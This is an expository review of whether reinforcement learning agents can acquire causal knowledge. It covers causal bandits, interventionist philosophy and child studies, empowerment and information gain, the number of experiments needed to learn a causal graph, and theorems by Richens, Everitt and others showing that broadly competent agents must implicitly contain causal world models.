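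Kekić and colleagues assume that each action, together with its own confounder, makes a separate contribution to the outcome, and that these contributions add up. They prove that observational data and trials on one action at a time then determine the effect of any combination, provided that both cover the same range of actions. Many combinations of drugs roughly fit this assumption, but it rules out model A, in which adverts have an effect only when there are emails. Saengkyongam and Silva (2020), in *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions*, allow the actions to interact, and assume instead that the random influences on each variable are Gaussian and add to the effects of its causes.

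A weaker kind of assumption says which actions interact with each other. Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, consider three switches, with eight possible settings, of which experimenters have tried six. They assume that the first and third switches do not act jointly on any part of the system, although each may act jointly with the second. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the odds under the untried setting "all on" then follow from three settings already tried:

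odds(1, 1, 1) = odds(1, 1, 0) × odds(0, 1, 1) / odds(0, 1, 0)

If the odds are even with only the second switch on, 2 to 1 with the first and second on, and 3 to 1 with the second and third on, then they are 6 to 1 with all three on, a probability of about 86 percent.

A neural network trained on the same six settings would also predict the result of the seventh. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues warn that such a prediction may depend more on the method's prior assumptions or built-in smoothing than on the data. If nobody has turned on two switches together, it's unclear why a general-purpose method should predict the effects of pairs accurately. The prediction might be right, but the agent's experience would not be the reason to trust it.

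Pearl's conclusion therefore needs a small amendment. Predicting the effects of untried actions always requires an assumption about how actions produce their effects, but that assumption need not be a full causal graph. A causal model is an especially useful assumption because it is modular. As *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) explains, if each variable has its own mechanism and an action replaces just one of them, an agent can learn the mechanisms from different data and combine them to predict something new. Richens and Everitt's theorem, discussed below, addresses whether agents can acquire a causal model merely by becoming competent in many environments.

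In a simulator, the simplest way to learn about an untried action is often to try it. That works for a few actions, but thirty on-off settings allow more than a billion combinations. The agent also can't use this method on variables that its controls don't reach.

### Choosing where to intervene

But giving an agent more controls does not always help. In *Causal Bandits*, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied bandit problems in which each choice is an intervention on a system whose causal graph the learner knows. An ordinary bandit algorithm can handle these problems by treating every intervention as a separate slot machine, but it then ignores what one intervention reveals about another. In *Structural Causal Bandits*, Lee and Bareinboim (2018) found that an agent that sets every variable it can may never find the best action, however many trials it runs.

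Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two switches, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden fair coin U. The operation ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

- X₂ = X₁ ⊕ U
- Y = X₂ ⊕ U

If the agent sets X₁ to 1 and leaves X₂ alone, the coin affects the reward Y twice and the two effects cancel, so Y is always 1. If the agent sets both switches, X₂ no longer responds to the coin. The agent cannot observe the coin and so cannot make up for this, and its average reward is 1/2 whatever values it picks.

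Trial and error can solve this problem if the agent can also leave a switch alone. Each of the two switches can then be set either way or left alone, which gives nine options. In simulations, an agent that searched all nine found the best one. The agent that always set both switches failed because its designers did not include the best action among its options.

The causal graph leaves the agent with fewer options to try. It shows that X₁ has no effect once the agent has set X₂, so the four options that set both switches are redundant. It also shows that doing nothing is never better than the best setting of X₁. The graph doesn't determine which of the remaining four options is best. If the reward were X₂ + U instead, setting X₂ to 1 would earn 1.5 on average, while setting X₁ would earn only 1. The agent has to run trials to find out which kind of system it is in.

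With ten such switches there would be 59,049 options, so ruling some out can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Lee and Bareinboim show which sets of variables could be worth setting for any given graph, and in their simulations an agent restricted to these sets learned orders of magnitude faster than agents that ignored the graph. If no hidden factor links the reward with the variables that influence it, the agent only needs to consider setting the reward's direct causes. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) extends the analysis to agents with several rewards.

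This work assumes that the agent already knows the graph. Lee and Bareinboim suggest that an agent without one could spend its first trials learning it, which also requires assumptions. *Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure* (2021) does not require a known graph but assumes that the agent observes every common cause of the variables it observes. This assumption rules out the hidden coin, which was the reason for leaving the second switch alone. The engineers who write a simulator can often work out its graph from the code. An agent that receives only states and rewards has to infer the graph from its trials or act without it.

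## The view that exploring for reward is too narrow for causal understanding

Pearl's objection concerns actions that an agent has not tried. The philosopher James Woodward and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik raise a different one, which would apply even to an agent that had tried everything it could do. Yiu and colleagues, whose group includes Gopnik, accept that reinforcement learning is closer to causal learning than purely associative learning is, because it relates interventions to their outcomes. But it is tied to the agent's own actions, and they think it has the wrong aim, because the agent investigates its environment only to earn more reward later. They see knowledge as the aim of causal learning, with practical benefits coming indirectly.

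### What interventionists mean by a cause

The argument relies on interventionism, a theory of causation. According to Woodward's *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, X causes Y, roughly, if some possible intervention on X, and on nothing else, would change Y.

An ideal intervention on a variable can affect an outcome only through that variable, so not every way of changing the variable counts as an intervention. For example, air pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the chance of a storm. Lowering the atmospheric pressure would lower the reading and bring more storms, but because of the pressure, not the barometer. If an experimenter instead set the needle by hand according to coin tosses, the correlation between readings and storms would disappear.

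This is the same operation as Pearl's do(x), but Woodward uses it to explain what causal claims mean. The definition does not mention people, so a gust of wind can be an intervention. But a doctor who unconsciously gives a new drug to the healthier patients is not intervening in the required sense. The intervention also does not have to be one that anyone could carry out. Yiu and colleagues write that to claim the moon causes the tides is to claim that the tides would change if we could move the moon.

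An agent that explores only for reward can easily miss causes in this sense. Woodward discusses birth control pills, which raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, trials that varied only the pill would show no change in thrombosis, and the direct effect would appear only if someone varied the pill while holding pregnancy fixed. An agent rewarded for preventing thrombosis would correctly learn that the pill makes no difference to its reward, and would have no reason to explore further.

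### From one's own actions to the world at large

Woodward distinguishes first-person, third-person and impersonal levels of causal understanding, which Yiu and colleagues treat as successive steps in both evolution and childhood. A first-person learner grasps that food comes when it presses a lever. A third-person learner grasps that the same relation holds when another animal presses it. A learner with impersonal understanding also grasps that the relation holds when nobody acts, for example when a falling branch hits the lever.

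Woodward takes an example from the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who imagine an ape watching the wind shake a tree branch until fruit falls. They would be astonished if the ape, having seen only this, then shook the branch to get fruit. Nobody had run the experiment when Woodward wrote. To pass it, the ape would have to recognize the shaking of the branch as an intermediate event that wind, a hand or a pulled vine could all produce. A purely first-person learner connects its own action directly to the reward, without separating out the event in between.

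A model-free agent's value estimates are much like this fused link. An estimate that a certain leap at the tree is worth 4 contains no information about branches. Some agents do learn world models from experience, and such a model could include the transition from a shaking branch to falling fruit. Yiu and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that even in model-based reinforcement learning, the model comes from outside the learning process. Reinforcement learning agents can also learn offline from other people's actions, although the hockey coach's mistake illustrates the danger of doing so.

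Animals can succeed by trial and error with little understanding of the task. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) reviews experiments in which capuchin monkeys had to push food out of a transparent tube without dropping it into a trap. A few succeeded after extensive trial and error, but their continued errors suggested they did not know why their successful actions worked. Some chimpanzees chose the correct end of the tube almost immediately, although researchers disagree about whether these chimpanzees understood the trap.

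In another experiment that Torresan and Baltieri describe, rats learned that a light led to both a noise and food. Later they had a lever that made the noise. They searched less eagerly for food when they had made the noise themselves than when it came on its own, as if they knew that a noise they had made was no evidence of the light. But this doesn't show that rats can devise an intervention to get something they want.

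Young children seem to learn cause and effect from people's actions before they learn it from events in which nobody acts. Yiu and colleagues describe a study of two-year-olds who watched a hand push a toy car against a block, which made a light come on. The children then pushed the car against the block to get the light. Other children saw the car move by itself. They looked towards the light in anticipation, so they had apparently learned the correlation, but they did not push the car. Children make causal inferences from correlations alone at around the age of four.

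### How causal learning could begin

Interventionism appears circular. We test whether X causes Y by intervening on X, but an intervention is something that causes X to change without affecting Y by another route. We therefore need causal knowledge to get causal knowledge. Woodward answers that the two pieces of knowledge are different. To test whether the barometer causes storms, we have to know that a hand can move the needle, not whether the needle affects the weather. This leaves open how we learned that a hand can move the needle.

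Gijsbers and de Bruin (2013) think in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity* that Woodward's definition can survive this regress. They compare the definition to defining a law as a rule made by the legislature, and the legislature as the body that the laws authorise to make them. These definitions may be right, but they leave unclear how anyone could identify the first law. Likewise, interventionism may correctly describe what causation is but make it a mystery how anyone starts to learn about it.

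Their solution begins with a simpler idea, that X causes Y if you can bring about Y by doing X. They treat "doing" as basic, so a learner can apply the idea without already knowing any causes. Suppose someone notices that apples fall when they kick a tree, and that the sun sets when they yawn. If they try kicking trees at odd times of day and suppressing their yawns, they will find that the apples still fall when kicked loose and that the sun sets without the yawn.

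These tests could mislead if something caused both the action and its apparent result. Gijsbers and de Bruin imagine a neuroscientist who monitors a person's brain and sounds a beep whenever it enters a state that leads the person to raise a hand. The person would wrongly conclude that raising a hand causes the beep. Such cases are possible but rare, and most ordinary correlations like this disappear once people break their habits. For example, sunrise may wake a person and start the birds singing, but getting up at midnight doesn't make the birds sing.

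The simple idea is limited because it covers only actions. People also want to reason that kicking shakes the branch and that a shaking branch drops its apples, and the second link is between two events that are not actions. Correlation is weak evidence for that link, because events in nature often have a common cause. The learner has to look for changes in the branch that, like actions, are independent of everything else that affects the apples. Woodward calls such a change an intervention, and the learner can now apply this concept using what it already knows about its own actions.

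Gijsbers and de Bruin present this as a reconstruction of how the concept could rationally develop, and claim only that it roughly matches how children develop. The stages overlap. In one study they cite, ten-month-olds who had practised pulling a cane to get a toy understood another person's cane-pulling better than infants who had only watched.

An exploring program is better placed than a child to take the first step, because it has no equivalent of the meddling neuroscientist if engineers keep its random exploration separate from everything else. The later steps are harder, as the program needs some way of representing the branch. On this account, though, it has a practical reason to take them, since an agent that understands the links between its action and the outcome can plan better. If so, an agent doesn't need a motive unconnected with reward to gain impersonal causal knowledge.

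### Movements are not interventions on things

Lansdell (2020) points out in *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents* that an agent in a physical environment doesn't usually have actions of the form "intervene on X". A robot can turn a joint or roll forward, but it has to discover which sequence of movements flips a light switch. A clumsy sequence might also knock over the lamp, and then the robot has changed two things at once.

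An agent that randomises its motor commands can learn what those commands do, but it can't directly set the variables they affect, just as doctors can assign diets but not cholesterol levels.

Lansdell illustrates what such an agent lacks with an example in which a broom slides down a wall and hits a switch, and a light comes on. A person who sees this can infer how to turn on the light. To do so, they must understand that the switch and the light are connected whether or not anyone is there, that the broom has just made use of this connection, and that some human movements could do the same. An agent could also learn to use the switch by trying it or by copying someone else, without this understanding.

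### What the agent explores for

Suppose a robot is in a room with a charging button and a dial that dims the lights. If it earns reward only for charging, it will learn about the button and then have little reason to touch the dial. If its owner later wants the lights dimmed, it will have to learn what the dial does from scratch.

Researchers have tried to broaden what agents learn by adding internal rewards for exploration, such as rewards for novelty or surprise. A well-known flaw in this approach is called the noisy television problem. Static never repeats, so it is always new and surprising, and the agent may watch it indefinitely without learning anything useful.

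Yiu and colleagues say that agents seeking information gain have the same problem, but this depends on how one measures the gain. If the reward is the error in predicting the next image, the agent can keep earning it from static forever. If the reward is the change in the agent's beliefs about how the television works, it should fall to zero once the agent has learned that the picture is random. Even then, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) object in *What Is Worth Representing?* that information gain rewards the agent for resolving any uncertainty, whether or not the answer is useful. For example, the robot could earn reward by counting the threads in the carpet.

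Empowerment is an alternative that rewards control. Its inventors, Daniel Polani and colleagues, wanted to explain how intelligence could arise in simple organisms that had to coordinate sensing and acting. The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is the state that results, and the maximum is over all the ways of distributing probability among the available actions. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result:

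I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Finding out which of four equally likely possibilities is true takes two yes-or-no questions, so their entropy is 2 bits.

If the dial has four settings that reliably give four levels of brightness, the robot can make all four levels equally likely, and no uncertainty about the brightness remains once it has chosen a setting. The dial scores 2 − 0 = 2 bits. An ordinary on-off switch scores 1 bit. The television shows a huge variety of pictures, but the robot's actions don't affect them, so the two entropies are equal and their difference is 0.

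Partial control gives an intermediate level of empowerment. Suppose that half of the time the dial moves to the level the robot chooses, and otherwise it moves to one of the four levels at random. The chosen level then appears with probability 5/8 and each of the others with probability 1/8. About 1.55 bits of uncertainty remain, which leaves an empowerment of 0.45 bits, less than that of the plain switch.

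Empowerment has a causal meaning because its formula makes the agent's choices independent of hidden factors. Any information the choices carry about the result must therefore come from their effect on it, not from a confounder as in the hockey coach's data.

Gopnik (2024), in *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain*, makes the stronger claim that an agent that learns an accurate causal model necessarily gains empowerment, and that an agent that gains empowerment will end up with a more accurate causal model, at least implicitly. This is plausible for things within the agent's reach, but neither half holds in general. Learning what causes the tides doesn't give anyone control over them. And under the standard formula, a robot at the dial has 2 bits of empowerment even before it learns which setting gives which brightness, so it can increase its empowerment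 just by moving closer to the dial.

An agent that seeks empowerment may also avoid things it ought to study. A car responds poorly to its controls on ice, so icy roads have low empowerment. A driving agent with this reward would tend to avoid them, which is sensible driving, but it would learn little about ice. Empowerment makes learning less dependent on reward, but the standard version still concerns only what the agent itself can do. Yiu and colleagues suggest applying the idea to other people's actions and to impersonal causes as well, but acknowledge that there is not yet a formal link between empowerment and causal models. *Towards Empowerment Gain Through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes one way to combine the two in a single agent.

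Dai and colleagues propose an internal version of empowerment, which measures how many different future models the agent could reliably reach by editing its present one. They compared this and ordinary empowerment with information gain in an experiment where 70 people investigated causal rules connecting flasks of various temperatures, colours and weights. At each step, participants chose how finely to measure the flasks and which property of which flask to change. Ordinary empowerment best predicted what they changed, and the internal version best predicted how finely they measured. Participants chose medium precision most often, in 43 percent of decisions. It distinguished enough values for the goals they had to reach, while the finest measurements were noisier.

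### How many experiments a causal graph requires

An agent designed to learn the whole causal graph, and not just to achieve control, could plan its experiments much more efficiently than by trying everything. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) calculated that N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables if each experiment randomises a single variable. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂(N) + 1 are enough, with the logarithm rounded down. In the worst case, no strategy can succeed with fewer.

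They prove this by considering pairs of variables. An experiment that randomises X but not Y shows whether X directly affects Y, but not whether Y affects X, because randomising X cuts off X's usual causes. To determine how the two are related, the experimenter also needs either an experiment that randomises Y but not X, or one that randomises neither and so shows whether they are directly connected. An experiment that randomises both shows nothing about the connection between them.

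Randomising half of the variables therefore tests many pairs at once. For example, one can label eight variables in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises one variable and not the other. A fourth experiment, with observation only, supplies the missing test. Eight variables therefore need four experiments instead of seven, and thirty variables need five instead of 29.

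Five experiments can be enough for thirty variables partly because each experiment is a long series of trials. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that each one reveals exactly which variables are independent of which. They also assume that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases the experimenter gets to see. The result is only a graph of which variables directly affect which others. It doesn't show how large the effects are or what every combination would do.

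A typical reinforcement learning agent falls far short of these conditions. It can randomise its own controls but not every variable in its environment. As it learns to favour the actions that yield the most reward, it stops producing the variation it would need to learn the rest of the causal graph.

### Children, adults and the star machines

Yiu and colleagues tested whether people recognise and prefer things they can control. In the first of two studies, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults saw three machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot. One machine produced stars of the same size whichever slot the narrator used. Another produced stars that matched the size of the slot. The last produced stars of random sizes. Participants watched nine stars come out of each machine, and all the stars stayed on the screen.

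The researchers then added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for an extra-small star. The best choice was the new slot on the machine whose slots controlled size. Participants also had to make hats of different sizes. They then had to make light bulbs of different brightness, which required them to apply what they had learned about size to a new property. Children chose suitable slots for the hats in 56 percent of cases, and adults did so in 87 percent.

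In the second study, 66 children and 60 adults operated two machines themselves. On one, the slot controlled the star's size while its brightness varied at random, and on the other, the slot controlled brightness while size varied. Participants had to ignore a conspicuous change they could not control.

| Task | Children correct | Adults correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-small star (first study) | 46% | 81% | 33% |
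| Dim light bulb (first study) | 48% | 69% | 17% |
| Extra-large star (second study) | 46% | 63% | 13% |
| Extra-bright star (second study) | 42% | 70% | 13% |

People can evidently work out which of an object's features they can control, and use that knowledge to produce something new. The first study also involved third-person learning, since participants had only watched the narrator. An agent that learned only from its own actions would have had nothing to learn from in that study.

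It is less clear that people seek empowerment for its own sake. Someone asked for an extra-small star has a goal, and a reward-seeker who understood the machines would pick the same slot as someone seeking empowerment. Participants' choice of which machine to keep is better evidence. When the purpose was to work at making new things, three-quarters of the adults chose the machine that offered both variety and control. When the purpose was play, 59 percent of adults chose it, but only 31 percent of children did. The children's choices were spread almost evenly over the three machines. Both groups liked the random machine more for play than for work. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially drawn to information, or that their answers were noisier.

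The evidence from babies suggests more directly that they like having control. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, so that kicking made it move. Three-month-old babies learned to kick, but they also alternated between kicking and keeping still, which reveals more about the connection than constant kicking would but gives them less movement to enjoy. In similar studies, babies kept working a mobile or lights even when they barely looked at them any more. They smiled and cooed when their actions reliably produced the effect, but not when it happened regardless of what they did.

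### When reward favours experiments

Defenders of reinforcement learning can reply that an agent doesn't need a separate motive to seek knowledge if its rewards depend on finding things out. For example, an agent might have ten moves, each of which it can use to press one of ten buttons or flip a switch. One button gives 1 point per press, and the switch gives no points but lights up that button. If the same button always gives the points, the agent will eventually learn to press it on every move for 10 points, and using the switch would waste a move.

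Now suppose the rewarded button changes at random from one episode to the next. An agent that always presses the same button averages 1 point. One that tries the buttons in turn until it finds the right one averages 5.5. One that uses the switch first always gets 9. Training on many such episodes would therefore favour using the switch, which gives no reward itself, only because it reveals which button is rewarded.

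Lansdell obtained this kind of result with a small neural network. In each episode, one of two causal models determined how three variables behaved, and the network earned a reward at the end for naming the right model. The models could look identical to an observer. When the network could perturb the variables, it learned within a few thousand episodes to use these interventions to identify the correct model.

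This weakens the claim that pursuing reward is incompatible with pursuing causal knowledge. Yiu and colleagues accept that such knowledge is useful in the long run. But the designer had to supply many different tasks and, in this case, reward the network specifically for getting the causal structure right. An agent trained this way has reason to investigate only what its tasks reward. If no task depends on the dimmer dial, even a wide variety of tasks won't lead the agent to turn it.

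Suitable tasks can also reward learning from events that the agent did not cause. In another of Lansdell's environments, an object bounces around a small room with three buttons, one of which opens a door. At first the agent can only watch. It then has ten moves to get out, too few to try every button, so it has to use what it saw the object do. Its moves are steps around the room, with no separate action for pressing a button. Lansdell reports that training across many tasks can produce causal learning even here, where the agent must work out which movements count as interventions.

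## The view that broad competence requires a causal model

Lansdell's networks learned to experiment because they could not succeed across many different tasks without finding out what caused what. Richens and Everitt prove a more general result. If an agent does nearly as well as possible under a large enough range of changes to its environment, anyone who knows how it would act under each change can infer an approximate causal model of the environment. The model becomes more accurate as the agent's regret falls, and is exact if the agent always chooses optimally.

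Richens and Everitt's result allows the agent to use any method. If the method works for every change in the range, the causal model can be worked out from the agent's choices, even if nobody designed the agent to have one. The result is aimed at people who expect neural networks to cope with new conditions in some other way, such as by treating similar situations alike.

### The changes the agent must cope with

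The environment in the theorem is a set of variables linked by a causal graph, with a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. Its reward depends on the decision and on some of the variables.

Richens and Everitt call a change to the environment a local intervention if it alters a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Fixing every car's speed at 50 is a local intervention, and so is adding 10 to whatever speed each driver would have chosen. "Halve the speed if the road is icy" is not, because it makes speed depend on ice. If speed already influenced ice, this rule would create a loop, so one must know the causal graph to tell whether the rule makes sense. A mixture of local interventions applies one of several at random, with stated probabilities.

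The theorem requires the agent to have low regret under every mixture of local interventions on all the variables, including those it can't observe. Its regret must also be low when some of its usual observations are missing. An on-off variable can be left alone, fixed on, fixed off or flipped, so ten of them already allow more than a million combinations before any mixing.

The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot practise under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment with random prescriptions. To make good decisions from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. An agent that has to detect the change for itself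 faces a harder task, so it needs at least the same knowledge.

There are several further assumptions. The variables must include every common cause of any two of them. There must be no single policy that is best in every environment, since an agent could follow that policy without knowing anything about its environment. The decision must not affect any variable that influences the reward, just as a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. This last condition excludes most of reinforcement learning, although later work relaxes it.

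Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. For example, if a variable changes how widely the reward varies but not its average, the best decision never depends on that variable and the agent can ignore it. Such exceptions require exact numerical coincidences. The recovered model also covers only variables that influence the reward, directly or through others. An agent rewarded only for charging its battery could satisfy the theorem without knowing anything about a dial that dims the lights.

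### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof treats the agent as a black box. We announce a change, see what the agent decides, and then vary the change until the decision switches. Ceriscioli and Mohan work through an example with one binary cause in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, and the example's numbers also suit a driving problem.

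Before each trip, an agent sets a car to drive fast or slowly. It earns 1 point for driving slowly on an icy road or fast on a dry one, and nothing otherwise. The road is dry on 70 percent of nights without frost and on 10 percent of nights with frost. We know the scoring rule, but not these percentages or even whether frost affects ice.

We first announce that there will be no frost, and the agent chooses fast. This tells us only that a dry road is more likely than an icy one. To find out how much more likely, we announce a mixture: with probability q there is no frost and nobody touches the road, and otherwise a crew covers it with ice. The chance of a dry road is now 0.7q. Driving fast is the better choice only while this exceeds one half, so as we lower q from 1, an optimal agent switches to slow at q = 5/7. We don't know the 0.7, but we can observe the switch, and we know that the chance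 of a dry road must be one half at that point. Therefore

P(dry | do(no frost)) = 0.5 / (5/7) = 0.7

We then announce frost. The agent chooses slow, so this time the mixture must include a crew that clears the ice. The agent switches to fast when q falls to 5/9, which gives a probability of ice of 0.5/(5/9) = 0.9. The chance of ice is 30 percent when we prevent frost and 90 percent when we impose it, so frost causes ice. We can infer this from the agent's choices between "fast" and "slow", which were its only outputs.

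The same method works for other rewards. Let Δ be the unknown average advantage of one decision over another under the change we want to study, and Δ′ the known advantage under the change we mix in. At the switching point the two decisions are equally good, so

qΔ + (1 − q)Δ′ = 0

and we can solve for Δ. In the frost-free case, Δ′ is −1, because driving fast on a road that is certainly icy earns one point less than driving slowly. With q = 5/7, Δ is 0.4, the difference between a 70 percent and a 30 percent chance of a point.

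In a longer causal chain, the proof works backwards from the reward. Once we know how frost affects ice, we can use the agent's choices to learn how cloud cover affects frost, and then what affects cloud cover. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes this as an induction that eventually covers everything upstream of the reward. To separate direct causes from indirect ones, the proof varies one variable at a time and holds the others fixed.

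Estimates from an agent with some regret are less precise. If the agent may lose up to 0.1 points on average, it can choose either setting whenever the chance of a dry road is between 45 and 55 percent, so it may switch too early or too late. Our estimate of the chance of ice could then be anywhere from 22 to 36 percent without frost and from 82 to 100 percent with frost. These ranges don't overlap, so we can still tell that frost matters. If frost only raised the chance of ice from 30 to 35 percent, the ranges would overlap and we could miss the connection. Richens and Everitt prove that the errors grow in proportion to regret when regret is small, and that weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph.

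They also prove the converse, that a good approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these changes. The model even works for a different reward, as long as that reward depends on the same variables. In Pearl's terms, the agent's choices determine the answers to all questions about interventions on the model's variables, but not the answers to hindsight counterfactuals.

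### Many goals in one fixed environment

Most reinforcement learning agents train in a single environment, where they may never encounter changes like these. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must have learned if its environment stays the same but its goals vary. They assume that the agent sees the complete state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs on a machine or else find an engineer.

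This proof also relies on choices between two options. Let P be the probability that a car on gravel halts in the next step if it brakes. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can sound the horn and then brake on gravel 100 times, halting at most k times, or it can flash its lights and then brake on gravel 100 times, halting more than k times. Its first action commits it to one option, and a competent agent picks the one more likely to succeed. If P is 0.7, the agent flashes its lights when k is well below 70 and sounds the horn when k is well above 70, so we can infer P from the value of k at which it switches.

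Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and suppose that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The estimate P̂ then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for sequences of 101 sub-goals and 0.007 for sequences of 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it maintains its relative success rate on long enough goals. The bound is less informative about rare events, because the possible error is larger in proportion to the probability. If P is 0.001, the error for sequences of 101 sub-goals could be nearly 0.005, almost five times P.

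The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour by such an agent gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired next state, but that doesn't determine how likely any action is to succeed.

Two papers weaken the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026) objects that real environments are often only partly visible and that many agents choose actions at random, and extends the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) also requires only low average regret over a set of test goals, instead of competence at every goal.

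Nayebi's argument shows why an agent can't hide its ignorance by randomising. Suppose one side of a bet succeeds 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. An agent that picks the worse side with probability w lowers its chance of success from 0.8 by 0.6w, a relative loss of 0.75w. If its relative loss is at most 3 percent, it can pick the worse side at most 4 percent of the time, so its choices still reveal which side is better.

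### Why goals reveal less than changes do

A transition model contains causal information because it gives the probability of each next state under each action. But it doesn't generally show how variables influence one another within a single time step. Suppose a car's state includes whether the road is icy and whether a warning lamp is lit, and ice switches on the lamp within the same step. The transition model gives the probability of each combination of ice and lamp after each action. Those probabilities could be exactly the same if the lamp froze the road instead.

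An agent can use these probabilities alone to plan for any goal, such as "reach a place where the road is dry and the lamp is off", so it can succeed without knowing which variable causes the other. That knowledge matters if somebody disconnects the lamp. An agent that knows the lamp merely responds to ice will still slow down on frosty nights, while one that believes the lamp causes the ice will expect a dry road. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one.

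The limitation depends partly on how the designer describes the environment. With shorter time steps, the ice would appear before the lamp came on, and the transition model would include some information about their order. An action that covered the lamp's sensor would also help distinguish the two possibilities. But if an agent never has to distinguish them, the theorem doesn't show that it can, however many goals it can reach.

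### Decisions with consequences and unannounced changes

A driving agent's actions change the traffic around it, so the requirement that decisions not affect the environment is a serious restriction. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), the final version of Ceriscioli and Mohan's paper, extends the 2024 theorem to such cases. "Mediation" means that the decision affects the reward through the environment, as when turning on a sprinkler earns reward by making the grass wet.

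In the workshop version, the method for recovering the causal graph assumes that the agent's policy is optimal under every change. It also requires knowledge of which variables the decision directly affects and how. An online learner with complete records could learn much of this from its own trials, as Schulte and Poupart argue. The method then recovers the remaining causal relations, which trials of the agent's own actions may not reveal. Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply it to sequences of decisions, where it can identify causal relations within a time step. The method succeeds where the fixed-environment theorem could not because it uses the agent's responses to changes in individual variables.

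In all of these results, the agent receives the goal or the change as input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that knows its goal but has to infer from experience which environment it is in. In the paper's example, a corridor leads to a fork, and the agent must reach the end of either the upper or the lower branch. In one environment the "up" and "down" controls work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The fork looks the same in both, so an agent without memory can't succeed more than 50 percent of the time overall. An agent with memory can press "up", notice which way it moved and correct itself.

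They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory contents in each when it reaches that state. This is much less than a causal model, because the memory need not distinguish environments that require the same actions or include information about what would happen after actions the agent has no reason to take.

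Yamin and colleagues can recover a transition model only if they also assume that the memory contains enough information to estimate the value of every action for additional test goals that depend on what happens in the next step. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since an agent that can evaluate every action for every such goal can already predict the next state. Nayebi points out that, in general, no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

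### Whether training produces such agents

The theorems assume a competent agent and show what it must have learned. They do not show that trial and error produces competent agents. Richens and Everitt say that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that this does not mean a simple reward signal is enough for it to learn one. If the training data are compatible with several causal models, the agent cannot learn which one is right, so it cannot reliably adapt.

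Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example in which an agent learns everything there is to know about the effects of its own actions and still faces this problem. A medical system chooses between two treatments, and recovery also depends on blood pressure. In training, 40 percent of patients recover on treatment 0 and 60 percent on treatment 1. The system then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that always improves their blood pressure. Two causal models fit the training data perfectly but give opposite advice:

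| | Recovery on treatment 0 | Recovery on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, model A | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, model B | 80% | 40% |

Two-fifths of the patients in training had good blood pressure without the drug, and the two models agree about them. The trials never showed how the other three-fifths would respond to each treatment if a drug improved their blood pressure. In model A, most of these patients recover on treatment 1 and none on treatment 0. In model B, all of them recover on treatment 0 and none on treatment 1. No number of further trials with the original two treatments would show which model is right.

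Bellot and colleagues use this example to explain why an observer can't always predict what a trained agent will do under new conditions. Like the observer, the agent can't tell from its own data which treatment is better. The data show only that, with the second drug, treatment 1 could be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better. If good blood pressure had been more common in training, this range would usually have been narrower and might have ruled out one of the treatments.

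An agent might still choose correctly after such training. A neural network could happen to favour model A because of its design or starting values, and it would then make good decisions if A is true. By the theorem, an agent that was right by luck about every relevant change would have a correct causal model. But the trials would not have given it that model, just as they would not have justified a network's lucky guess about two switches that nobody had turned on together.

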